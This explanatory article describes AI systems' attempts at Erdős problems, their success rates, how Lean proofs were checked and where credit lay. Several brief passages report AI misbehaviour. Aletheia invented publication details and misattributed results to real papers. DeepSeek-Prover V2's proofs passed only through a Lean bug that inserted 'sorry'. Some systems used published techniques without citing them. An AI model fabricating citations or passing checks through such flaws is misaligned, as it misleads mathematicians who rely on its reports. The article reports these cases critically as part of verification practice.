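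The 1.9% may be slightly too low as a measure of what the model could do. The verifier may have rejected some correct proofs, and nobody graded drafts for the 488 problems without an approved answer. The team also accepted that its quick first reading could make its judgements noisier. The run used a Gemini model from November 2025, and by January Google DeepMind had a substantially stronger one.

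With that January model, Aletheia did far better on an internal test of PhD-level exercises, where more than 82% of the answers it returned were correct. Part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the open problems. Aletheia could not solve most of them, so its verifier had many more wrong proofs to catch, and repeated drafts gave it several chances to miss one on each problem. As an illustration, if the verifier wrongly approves 2% of flawed drafts and Aletheia writes ten independent drafts for a problem it cannot solve, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over 600 such problems, this would produce about 110 wrong answers, not far from the actual 137.

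### Four kinds of correct answer

Feng and colleagues divide the 13 results into four classes.

| Class | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Gave the first known answer to one part of a longer question | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Produced a solution that people later found in earlier work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
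| Literature identification | Found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

That makes four new solutions and nine existing ones. The first version of the paper listed five new and eight existing, because it included Problem 935 among the new ones.

The solution to Problem 652 relies almost entirely on a known theorem. Suppose that, among n points in the plane, k points each have fewer than α√n different distances to the rest. Erdős asked whether the smallest possible α must grow without limit as k grows. The proof draws circles around each of the k points, one for every distance. This makes fewer than kα√n circles, and each of the other n − k points lies on k of them. A 1998 theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how often points and circles can meet, which implies that α is at least a constant times k^(1/4). Aletheia quoted the theorem with the wrong exponents and cited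 a 1992 source for it, in which the team could find no such result. The argument works with the correct exponents.

The question in Problem 654 is whether, among n points with no four on a common circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half the points on the vertical axis, at heights ±3^k, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions ±2^j. A circle through four of them would have to meet each axis twice, which would make a power of 3 equal to a power of 2. From any point, the points on the other axis come in mirror pairs at equal distances, so every point has fewer than 3n/4 different distances. In other papers, Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia also tried that version but got it wrong, so the team counts the result as partial.

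Problem 1040 is about polynomials with leading coefficient 1 whose roots all lie in a given infinite set F. It concerns the smallest area on which such a polynomial can have absolute value below 1, or the limit these areas approach if there is no smallest. Erdős and two co-authors asked whether this area depends only on the "transfinite diameter" of F, a measure of how widely a large number of its points can be spread. Aletheia showed that it does not by comparing two sets whose transfinite diameter is zero. If F consists of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, every such polynomial is below 1 in absolute value throughout a disc of radius 1/2, so the area is at least π/4. If F also contains a copy of these points a distance R away, the polynomial z(z − R) gives an area of at most 2π/(R² − 4), which is as small as one likes for large R. In answering a second part of the problem, Aletheia misapplied a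 published result.

The boundary between new work and rediscovery is also a matter of judgement. Problem 659 asks for n points that determine at most a constant times n/√(log n) different distances, such that any four of them determine at least three. Aletheia took points from a slanted lattice that contains no squares or equilateral triangles. Adam Sheffer had published essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post, using an argument he had found with Ben Lund. The post does not rule out one arrangement of four points, a trapezoid whose base is as long as its diagonals. Aletheia's proof does, but the team still classed it as a rediscovery.

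To see how much the repeated checking had helped, the team gave the same 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and about twice as much computation per problem. Feng and colleagues report that it solved eight. It found seven of the eight solutions that Aletheia had worked out itself, missing only Problem 1040, but just one of the five that Aletheia had found in the literature. Aletheia's advantage on these problems seems to have been mostly in literature search. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the team chose problems that Aletheia had solved and did not test Deep Think on problems that Aletheia had missed.

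### Problem 1051 and irrational sums

The result the team rates highest concerns sums of the form 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …, where a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … are whole numbers. Such a sum can be rational, as with 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum must be irrational if the numbers grow so fast that, for some fixed c > 1, a_n is eventually at least c^(2^n). At exactly that rate, the number of digits roughly doubles at each step.

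The sequence 4, 16, 256, …, whose terms are 2^(2^n), is an easy case. The terms of the sum are 1/2⁶, 1/2¹², 1/2²⁴, …, so in binary the sum has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48, … and 0 everywhere else. Because the gaps between the 1s keep growing, the digits never settle into a repeating block, so the sum is irrational. Most sequences don't produce such a simple pattern.

Aletheia proved that the sum is always irrational. The proof first drops finitely many terms from the beginning. Their total is rational, so the whole sum is irrational exactly when the remaining tail is. In the tail, every number is at least 2 and the growth condition still holds. Call these numbers b₁, b₂, b₃, …, and suppose the tail adds up to a fraction p/q.

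Let P_n be the product of the first n of these numbers, and let R_n be what is left of the sum after its first n − 1 terms. Suppose the sum is a fraction with denominator q. Multiplying by P_n clears the denominators of the terms already added, and multiplying by q clears the denominator of the total, so qP_nR_n is a positive whole number and must be at least 1. But if P_nR_n becomes arbitrarily small, qP_nR_n falls below 1 for some n, so the sum cannot be a fraction. Feng and colleagues describe this as a classical method that applies Mahler's criterion, a test for irrationality.

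In the easy example, P₃ is 2¹⁴ and R₃ is just over 2⁻²⁴, so q would have to be at least about 1,000. At n = 4 it would have to be at least about 260,000, and the minimum keeps rising with n.

The general case is harder because Erdős's condition sets only a minimum rate of growth. If the numbers sometimes jump, P_n can be very large when R_n is not small enough to offset it. Aletheia's proof shows that if the sum were rational, such jumps would be impossible, because each number would be at most 3q/2 times the product of all the earlier ones. Each P_n would then be at most a constant times the square of the one before. It follows that the 2^n-th root of b_n approaches a limit L, which the growth condition makes larger than 1. Then P_n is roughly L^(2·2^n) and R_n is roughly L^(−3·2^n). Their product shrinks roughly like L^(−2^n) and eventually falls below 1/q, which contradicts the assumption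 that the sum is rational.

Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer accepted it. The fifth rejected it because it justified an important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Debate did not settle the disagreement, so the team published a proof from a later run, which it did for no other problem. Barreto has since formalized the solution in Lean.

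In their companion paper, Feng and colleagues grade mathematical significance from 0 to 4. They give Problem 1051 a 1, for "minor novelty", and Problems 652, 654 and 1040 a 0, the level of an olympiad problem or a PhD student's exercise. A generalization of Problem 1051 got a 2, which means publishable research, but Deep Think only proposed a broader statement with a non-rigorous argument. Barreto and four other mathematicians extended the statement further and wrote the proof.

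### Problem 1089 and a remark from 1981

Problem 1089 concerns the number of points in d-dimensional space needed to guarantee at least n different distances. In the plane, three points can all be the same distance apart but four cannot, so four points guarantee two distances. In d dimensions, d + 2 points do. Erdős asked whether, for each fixed n, the required number divided by d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d grows.

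The limit exists, and for n ≥ 2 it equals 1/(n − 1)!. Let s = n − 1, and consider all lists of d + 1 zeros and ones that contain exactly s ones. There are C(d + 1, s) such lists. Treated as points, they fit in a d-dimensional space and have only s different distances between them, because the distance between two lists depends only on how many ones they share. Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton proved in 1983 that a set in d-dimensional space with at most s distances has at most C(d + s, s) points. For large d, both numbers are close to d^s/s!.

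Aletheia cited the 1983 theorem, which supplies the harder half of the proof. It did not cite the 1981 paper in which the Bannais had already answered the question, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. The two papers have the same title, except that the later one ends in "II".

### Problem 75 and Erdős's own slip

Aletheia correctly answered Problem 75 as written, but the problem is not among the 13. It concerns infinite graphs that need ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable number) if points joined by a line must have different colours. Erdős asked whether the finite parts of such a graph can still be simple, in the sense that, for every ε > 0, any sufficiently large finite set of n points includes more than n^(1−ε) with no lines between them.

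Aletheia used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives graphs that need ℵ₁ colours but whose finite parts need many colours only when they are enormous. With the growth rate Aletheia chose, any million points need at most seven colours, so more than 140,000 of them share a colour and have no lines between them. The number of colours grows so slowly with n that the condition holds for every ε.

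A stronger version, also mentioned on the site, requires the set without lines to contain a fixed share of the n points. A different internal model produced a proof for a share of one quarter, but one step was invalid. The team repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sizes that can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. The team then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. It was unclear from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

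Outside experts then noticed that the question was missing a condition, that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ points. The graph in the proof of the stronger version has more. Bloom had copied the wording accurately from a 1995 paper, so comparing the website with its cited source would not have revealed the error. Erdős had left out the condition in that paper, although he included it in the 1982 paper and in another paper of 1995.

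### Novelty, memory and credit

The team's search for earlier solutions took so long partly because a solution might be almost anywhere, whereas a mathematician can check a two-page argument without reading much else. For these problems, earlier solutions turned up in a remark, a blog post and the comment thread of a different Erdős problem.

Aletheia's references were not a reliable guide to its sources, so they could not rule out the "subconscious plagiarism" that Feng and colleagues warn of. For Problem 1105, it invented publication details for a paper that was still unpublished. Feng and colleagues found that training the model to search the web greatly reduced references to nonexistent papers, but the model still attributed results to real papers that do not contain them.

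Another case comes from First Proof, the February 2026 test on unpublished research questions. The mathematician who set question 10 reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that two AI systems solved it using a published technique that was not in the mathematician's own solution. Neither cited a source. The mathematician became suspicious only because the two answers were so similar, a clue that is missing when only one system solves a problem.

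### The public database of attempts

*Problem Hunting with LLMs* is Mehmet Mars Seven's public record of failed and successful attempts. It accepts work only from leading models, and names GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5. Readers can give each attempt one of nine labels. An attempt is "incorrect" if the reasoning fails, a "technicality" if it answers only the problem's literal wording, and "known" if it reproduces an existing result. "Accepted" requires a citation that confirms the solution. Other labels cover trivial, partial, plausible and unreviewed attempts.

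The site's separate "solved" label means only that a model claimed a solution, so counting those entries would greatly overstate success. Contributors also choose which attempts to submit, so the collection is less complete than Google DeepMind's run, although it covers more models.

In January, Tao used this database to put the success rate at one or two percent, which is close to Aletheia's 1.9%. The comparison is rough because he did not specify which labels he counted as successes. Aletheia's rate falls to 1.1% if literature finds are excluded, and to 0.6% if all known solutions are.

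The success rate per attempt also differs from the share of problems AI can solve. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's estimate that one to two percent of the open problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help. If he is right, repeated attempts on the rest would achieve little. If instead each attempt on any problem had an independent 1.5% chance of success, 50 attempts per problem would solve more than half the list.

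The results fit Tao's description better. By the time Feng and colleagues published, other people had independently obtained five of Aletheia's 13 results. If successes were spread at random over 700 problems, two systems with 13 successes each would share about 0.25 problems on average. But six of the eight full solutions that the team listed as new and autonomous in early 2026, including Problem 728, came from other AI work on problems that Aletheia had failed to settle in December. So Aletheia's run missed a good part of what AI tools could solve that winter.

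## What computer-checked proofs settled and what they could not

Mathematicians had to read Aletheia's answers to find the 137 that were fundamentally flawed. Others working on Erdős problems that winter used Lean to check proofs for errors. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a flawed proof, but it could have accepted the 50 answers that were correct only if the problem was read in a way Erdős did not intend.

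### From an informal argument to Lean

Usually somebody first gave the problem to an LLM such as GPT-5.2 Pro, which wrote an argument in mathematical prose. They then gave the argument to Aristotle, which tried to translate all of it into Lean code, and Lean's kernel checked the code. An employee of Harmonic described the translation step in *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a discussion started by the user cod1r. If the informal proof is correct, Aristotle has a good chance of translating it, so a successful translation is strong evidence for the argument. A failed translation is harder to interpret, because the argument may have a gap or Lean's library may lack something the argument needs.

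The theorem's statement must also be written in Lean, which was not yet possible for many famous conjectures. In November 2025 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who promotes Lean among mathematicians, cited the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. Lean's library could define the curve but neither quantity.

Aristotle could also work without an LLM's draft, as it did on Problem 124 in November. By 2 December it had also solved Problem 481. In Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, somebody asked why nobody was running Aristotle on the whole list. Bloom replied that people probably were, and that he would be surprised if Boris Alexeev, who had run it on Problem 124, was not trying quite a few. But each problem took Aristotle perhaps a few hours, and Bloom expected it to contribute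 nothing new on almost all of them. He placed both solved problems at the easy end of the list.

The finished code is hard to read, so people often translated it back into prose, as Sothanaphan did for Problem 728. One such translation in March 2026 led to an unexpected finding.

### The gap in the proof for Problem 650

Problem 650 starts with any m different positive whole numbers, the largest of which is a, and any interval of length 2a, not counting its endpoints. Erdős wanted to know how many of the numbers can always be paired with a multiple of themselves inside the interval, without using any multiple twice. For 100 numbers, earlier results put the answer between 10 and 20. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*, proved that it is 20. For any m of at least 4, they proved that it is 2√m, rounded up.

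The strategy came from GPT-5.4 Pro. To show that 20 pairs are always possible, the proof cuts the interval in half. For each number n in the set, let u be its largest multiple in the first half, so that u + n is in the second half. Each n gives a different pair (u, u + n), because the two members differ by n. If the 100 numbers have p multiples in the first half and q in the second, there are only pq possible pairs, so pq must be at least 100 and p + q at least 20. The same argument applies to every subset, and a generalization of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matchings, then gives the 20 pairs.

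The proof needs a separate argument when the interval begins at a multiple of a. The only multiple of a inside the interval is then the midpoint, so the proof reserves the midpoint for a. Any other number that divides the midpoint then needs a new pair. ChatGPT's draft gave a rule for choosing one, but the rule could assign the same pair to two numbers, which made the count invalid.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. Suppose the set contains 1, 2 and 5, and the interval runs from 10 to 20, so the midpoint is 15. An obvious pair for 1 is (14, 16), one step to either side, but 2 already has that pair. Aristotle's rule is to take two steps to either side when the midpoint is an odd multiple of n and 2n is less than a. This gives 1 the pair (13, 17), and van Doorn and his co-authors prove that no two numbers ever collide.

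Van Doorn and colleagues found the flaw in ChatGPT's rule only after Aristotle had finished the formal proof. They describe this as worrying and confusing, since Lean's kernel had accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they saw that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked, and they use that version in their paper. The Lean file has 1,116 lines and 42 lemmas, and the team cut the original written proofs to about half their length.

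The kernel had checked Aristotle's code, so the fault in ChatGPT's draft did not put the theorem in doubt. But the kernel had not checked the draft itself, so a complete Lean proof does not show that the informal argument behind it was correct. Scoring GPT-5.4 Pro by whether its draft led to a Lean proof would have counted a faulty draft as correct.

### The two versions of Problem 124

In Problem 124, Aristotle's proof was correct, but it proved an easier theorem than people first thought. Given a list of different bases, all at least 3, the problem is to determine whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum with one term for each base. Each term must use only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 = 9 + 4 + 7, where the terms are 100 in base 3, 10 in base 4 and 10 in base 7.

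The one condition on the bases is that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Carl Pomerance had observed that without this condition, infinitely many numbers cannot be written as such a sum.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements, sets out both versions:

| | Easier version | Harder version |
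|---|---|---|
| Powers of d allowed in the sum | 1, d, d², … | Only d^k and above, for any chosen k ≥ 1 |
| Extra condition on the bases | None | No factor common to all of them |
| Source | Erdős, 1997 | Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996 |
| Standing on the page | Solved by Alexeev using Aristotle | Conjecture |

A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of different powers of d, so the easier version asks which numbers are sums of entries from a combined list of the bases' powers, with each entry used at most once. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Suppose the powers used so far add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. If the next power u is at most S + 1, adding it extends the unbroken run to S + u, a result known as Brown's criterion.

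The condition on the fractions ensures that u is never too large. For each base d, the powers that come before u are 1, d, d², ..., d^(e−1), where d^e is at least u. They add up to (d^e − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (u − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the total S is therefore at least (u − 1) times the sum of the fractions. That sum is at least 1, so S is at least u − 1. The run therefore never breaks, and every whole number has such a sum, not only the large ones.

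The argument depends on the 1s at the start of the list. In the harder version with k = 1, the list for the same bases begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, so no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Without an unbroken run of sums to build on from the start, a proof would have to show that one eventually appears. The bases also need to have no common factor, because if they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even.

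### How people corrected the announcement

Vlad Tenev of Harmonic announced the result on X as a solution to the 1996 paper's problem, which had been open for nearly 30 years. On the morning of 30 November, Anh Nguyễn asked on the Lean forum whether it was a big deal, linking to a post about it. Buzzard answered within 45 minutes that, before everyone went crazy, someone who cared about Erdős problems had to confirm that the formal statement was right. There seemed to be some issue with the one in Google DeepMind's collection. He added that people also had to check the literature for an earlier solution.

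Bloom posted his assessment about two and a half hours later. He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly answered a question Erdős had asked, but it was the easier of two versions, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He put the solution at the level of a mathematics competition, where AI already did well, and would not have been surprised if the problem had appeared in a competition, and so perhaps in the training data. He also pointed out that nobody may have seriously tried the problem in those 30 years, and that he had only written it on the site and moved on.

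Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. Bloom planned to keep the entry open, add the condition about common factors, and mention the easier version in the remarks.

It is unclear whether Erdős meant only the harder version. He posed the easier one by himself in two obscure problem collections, where Bloom speculated that he may have miswritten the question. But the 1996 paper does not mention the short solution to the easier version, which Bloom took as weak evidence that Erdős and his three coauthors had overlooked it. If so, Aristotle found something Erdős had missed, though the announcement credited it with the wrong theorem.

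### How a formal proof can mislead

The simplest problem is code that doesn't compile. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Jason Rute (2025) noted that this often happens with proofs from cranks and AI systems. A project can also compile without including the file that contains the main theorem, so the checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks readers to build the whole project and check that the build includes that file.

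A file that compiles may still rest on unproved assumptions. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, and the kernel then accepts whatever follows from it. The placeholder `sorry` also works as an axiom, and the editor still shows the double blue tick for a proved theorem when the `sorry` is in an earlier lemma that the theorem uses. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, reveals both. It should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

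This test would have caught a real mistake. In April 2025 a forum user noticed that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that let a failed search for a proof step insert `sorry` without a warning.

A wrong statement is harder to detect, because the proof is valid. On 10 January 2026, Tao (2026) described an example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. AlphaProof had very quickly proved an inequality from a project on prime numbers. The formal version contained n^(3/2), but Lean had treated 3/2 as a division of whole numbers, which rounds down to 1. AlphaProof had therefore proved a statement with n in place of n^(3/2). For n = 100, that makes the term 100 instead of 1,000. GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written the formal statement, and Tao thought he was probably at fault for not reviewing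 it carefully enough.

Tao pointed out that a person might have noticed the inequality was suspiciously easy, whereas an AI tool may not. He considered the error a minor setback because it would have surfaced when someone tried to use the inequality later in the project. Usually no later step depends on the solution to an Erdős problem, so a similar error there could go unnoticed for much longer.

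Other conventions in Lean's library can have the same effect. Division by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects odd but valid consequences, including a theorem that gives the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. If someone wrote the condition in Problem 124 with whole-number division, every fraction 1/(d − 1) would round down to 0, and the theorem would be true only because no list of bases met its condition.

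To test for this, a reader can try small numbers in the formal statement and look for at least one case that meets all its conditions. The reader should also look up every definition it uses, since a file can redefine familiar symbols. A theorem's name is not evidence of what the theorem states. The Lean community's checklist warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. For a theorem not already stated in Lean's library, the checklist requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

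Rute proposed that people agree on the formal statement of an open problem before anyone offers a proof. A program such as Comparator can then check that a proof proves exactly that statement. The agreed statement may still be wrong, which is why the contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection, rely on careful human review and planned to use AlphaProof to look for mistakes. A lesser-known theorem may have no agreed statement. Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, thought an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper, even when the author is honest and helpful.

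The kernel can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. Checking the proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk, although the release note explains that an attacker could combine bugs in two of them. *Validating a Lean Proof*, from the Lean Language Reference, recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. In an honest attempt at an Erdős problem, a mistake in the statement is much more likely to cause trouble than a kernel bug.

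### Valid, intended and new

A reader of a formal proof has to ask whether the proof is valid, whether the statement is the one Erdős meant, and whether the result is new. Lean answers only the first, and the other answers vary widely among problems with a valid Lean proof:

| Problem | The question Erdős meant? | New? |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | The easier of two versions | No earlier solution identified, but Bloom suspected one |
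| 397 | Yes | No, a 2012 olympiad selection problem was nearly the same |
| 650 | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |
| 728 | A reconstruction agreed on the forum | No earlier solution found |

Comparing the Lean file with the website would not always answer the second question, because the website's wording can be wrong, as it was for Problem 75.

The kernel has no access to the literature, so it accepts copied and original proofs alike. Formal proof did make it easier to look for earlier work, because people could start searching without first spending days checking whether the argument was correct.

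## What people did and what the AI did

The evidence for which ideas came from a person and which came from an AI is in prompts, forum posts and the word of the people involved, because a Lean file doesn't show this. By mid-January 2026 there was enough of this evidence for Tao to look for a pattern, and he saw a trade-off between how much AI was involved in a solution and how difficult or novel the solution was.

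### Tao's four types of solution

Tao placed the recent solutions on a spectrum with four types. The examples in the last column fit his descriptions.

| What the AI did | What the solution was like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem autonomously | Short, mostly using a standard technique | Problem 728 |
| Improved an existing solution by a person or an AI | A partial solution made complete, for instance, or better constants | Problem 729 |
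| Gave people a key calculation or the proof of a key step | Moderately complicated and novel | Problems 367, 848 and 1026 |
| Helped with code, numerics, references or pictures | A difficult research paper, mostly by traditional means | Three questions about consecutive numbers |

The types overlap, since GPT-5.2 Pro fully solved Problem 728 by improving a partial solution, and Tao put that kind of improvement in the second row. The last example is a paper by Tao and Joni Teräväinen about the prime factors of consecutive whole numbers. Yanjiang (2026) explains in *When Numbers Become Strangers* that they used a single probabilistic method to settle three of Erdős's conjectures.

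In a follow-up post that The Decoder summarises, Tao described the trade-off as partly a selection effect. Autonomous workflows are easy to run on hundreds of problems, so people use them on the long tail, where solutions are often simple. The definitions of the types add to the effect, because a problem that needs an idea the model doesn't produce stays unsolved until a person supplies the idea, and the result then counts as a collaboration. The autonomous solutions therefore include only problems that the models of the time could solve, and the trade-off can change whenever the models improve.

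### Problem 1026: from a vague question to packing squares

Problem 1026 involved more people and tools than most. Tao described the work on his blog in December 2025. The problem starts with a list of different numbers, such as 3, 1, 4, 2. A monotone subsequence is a selection from the list, in the original order, that only rises or only falls, such as 3, 4 or 4, 2. Erdős asked for the largest possible sum of a monotone subsequence, but he didn't say what form the answer should take. A computer can find the answer for any particular list by trying every selection, so he presumably wanted a general bound.

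Forum users made this precise by asking what share of the total of n positive numbers one can always find in a monotone subsequence. In the example, 3 and 4 make up 7 of the total of 10. Stijn Cambie worked out small cases and conjectured that, for k² numbers, the guaranteed share is 1/k.

It cannot be more than that, as an example with k blocks of k nearly equal numbers shows. The numbers fall within each block, and every block is slightly higher than the one before. A falling subsequence must stay inside one block, and a rising one can use only one number from each block. Either way it contains at most k of the k² numbers, or about 1/k of the total.

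Boris Alexeev gave the conjecture to Aristotle, which proved in Lean that the share is always at least 1/k. Koishi Chan soon found a short proof based on a classical theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres, which guarantees that any sequence of N different numbers has a monotone subsequence of length at least √N. After scaling, one can treat the numbers in the list as whole numbers. Chan replaced each number m with a block of m² nearly equal numbers, arranged so that no monotone subsequence contains more than m of them. Applying the theorem to this longer list gives the 1/k bound for the original.

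The restatement in terms of squares leads to the same bound. Each number x in the list gets a square with side x. The horizontal coordinate of the square's top right corner is the largest sum of a rising subsequence that ends at x, and the vertical coordinate is the largest sum of a falling one that ends there. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the corners are at (3, 3), (1, 4), (7, 4) and (3, 6).

These squares never overlap. If a later number is larger than an earlier one, it can extend any rising subsequence that ends at the earlier number, so its square lies entirely to the right of the earlier square. If it is smaller, its square lies entirely above. The squares fit in a rectangle whose sides are the largest rising sum and the largest falling sum, here 7 by 6. If S is the larger of those sums, the total area of the squares is at most S². For k² numbers with total T, this area is at least T²/k²,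 so S is at least T/k.

That left the lists whose length is not a perfect square. Tao used AlphaEvolve to search for lists in which every monotone subsequence has a small share of the total. From the results, he guessed that the guaranteed share for a list of n = k² + 2a + 1 numbers, with a between −k and k, is k/(k² + a). For five, six and seven numbers this gives 1/2, 3/7 and 2/5. AlphaEvolve's lists could show only that the share is no larger than this. Lawrence Wu then pointed out a link with another of Erdős's questions, about packing squares into a larger square, and a published theorem on that question implied that the share is no smaller.

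A day later, earlier work turned up that already contained part of the result. The packing theorem covers every n, including the case Aristotle had proved, so a person who had seen Wu's connection at the start could have proved the result without either AI tool. But nobody had seen it in the months the problem had been on the site, and the formula that the theorem confirmed came from AlphaEvolve's examples.

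### Problems 848 and 367

Problem 848 is about sets of whole numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for every a and b in the set, including when a = b. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, since 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. They make up 4% of all whole numbers. Erdős asked whether this set is the largest possible once N is large enough.

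Wouter van Doorn had posted a first bound on the forum, using the case a = b. If the square of a prime p divides a² + 1, then p is one more than a multiple of 4, and a leaves one of two remainders when divided by p². For p = 5 the remainders are 7 and 18, which cover 8% of all numbers. For p = 13 the share is about 1.2%. All such primes together cover 10.5%, so no set can contain a larger share of the numbers.

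Bubeck and colleagues describe how Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro for a better argument, in a prompt based on a comment by Cambie. The model reasoned for 21 minutes and proposed using a single unexpected member of the set to restrict all the others. Suppose the set contains a number b whose remainder when divided by 25 is neither 7 nor 18. If another member a leaves one of those remainders, 25 cannot divide ab + 1, so the square of some other prime must. This rules out nearly two-thirds of the candidates for a, leaving at most 2.9% of all numbers. Members with other remainders add at most 2.5%, for a total of at most about 5.5%.

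If b is even, ab + 1 is odd and 4 cannot divide it either, which lowers the total to 3.8%. That is less than 4%, so a set as large as the one Erdős described cannot contain such an even b. A proof with further cases also rules out odd b, and then shows that mixing the remainders 7 and 18 doesn't produce a larger set.

GPT-5 Pro also tried to turn its idea into a full proof but made numerous errors, so Sawhney completed the argument. He and Sellke describe the model's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". They add that models are too confident in existing methods and often overlook obvious counterexamples to plausible strategies. They find this unsurprising because mathematicians seldom publish why an approach fails.

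On Problem 367, a person had the main idea and AI tools helped to finish and check the proof, almost the reverse of Problem 848, where people finished an AI's idea. Van Doorn came up with the construction but left one step unproved. Yang, Mulat and Chen (2026) report in *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* that Tao supplied the last piece with Gemini's help and Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize the proof. Both problems fit the third row of Tao's spectrum, so that row doesn't show whether the main idea came from a person or an AI.

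### How Barreto and Price worked

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who produced the solution to Problem 728, became friends in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI. Price had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. In December they began giving ChatGPT batches of Erdős problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that they chose problems at random and used the free version until an AI researcher gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

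They soon noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. So they hid this and worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were, which Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting" the model. This was their impression from using the model, and they did not test it with a controlled comparison. If they are right, some attempts on open problems may have failed because of the prompt.

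Price also used the chatbot to check its own work. He copied a proposed solution into a fresh chat, asked it to find errors, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. AI companies have automated similar cycles, and Aletheia's verifier and reviser work in much the same way. A fresh chat starts without the reasoning that led to the draft, so it may find a flaw that the first chat missed. But both chats use the same model, which will miss some mistakes every time, just as Aletheia's verifier missed many.

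Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. Barreto, who was studying mathematics at Cambridge, could judge more and helped find mathematicians willing to check the rest. For Problem 728, Aristotle produced a proof that Lean's kernel could check, so neither of them had to check the logic himself. Lean would not have helped with Problem 333, where their mistake was missing Erdős's own 1977 paper.

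The two friends divided the work similarly on Problem 1196 in April 2026. The problem concerns primitive sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Price gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro on a Monday afternoon without knowing the problem's history, and after about 80 minutes the model returned what looked to him like a correct solution. He sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and told experts.

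Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had tried the problem himself, told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor". An expert had to sift through it to work out the argument. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it, and in May they, Price, Barreto and others published a paper on the problem. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem before began with the same standard moves. GPT-5.4 Pro instead used a formula that was well known in related fields but that nobody had applied to this kind of question. The solution therefore combined a high level of AI involvement with a new approach, which was unexpected given January's trade-off.

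### The jobs that stayed with people

People still had several jobs to do before a model's answer could lead to a change on Bloom's site. Someone had to choose the problem and, if Erdős had stated it vaguely, decide what it should mean. Problem 1026 had no definite statement to prove, so people had to make this decision before any tool could help, whereas for Problem 728 they made it after the first AI proof.

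People still did the other jobs, some of them with help from AI tools. KoishiChan found papers that AI searches had missed, and Nat Sothanaphan checked the text on Problem 728 that he had written with ChatGPT and put his name on it. Alexeev ran Aristotle on other people's arguments and on problems he had chosen. Most of these people were volunteers, and some had never met.

Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were also interested in the problems and had stronger models of their own. The forum probably helps explain this. An amateur with a possible proof could post it there and often hear within hours whether it answered the right question and whether someone had already solved the problem.

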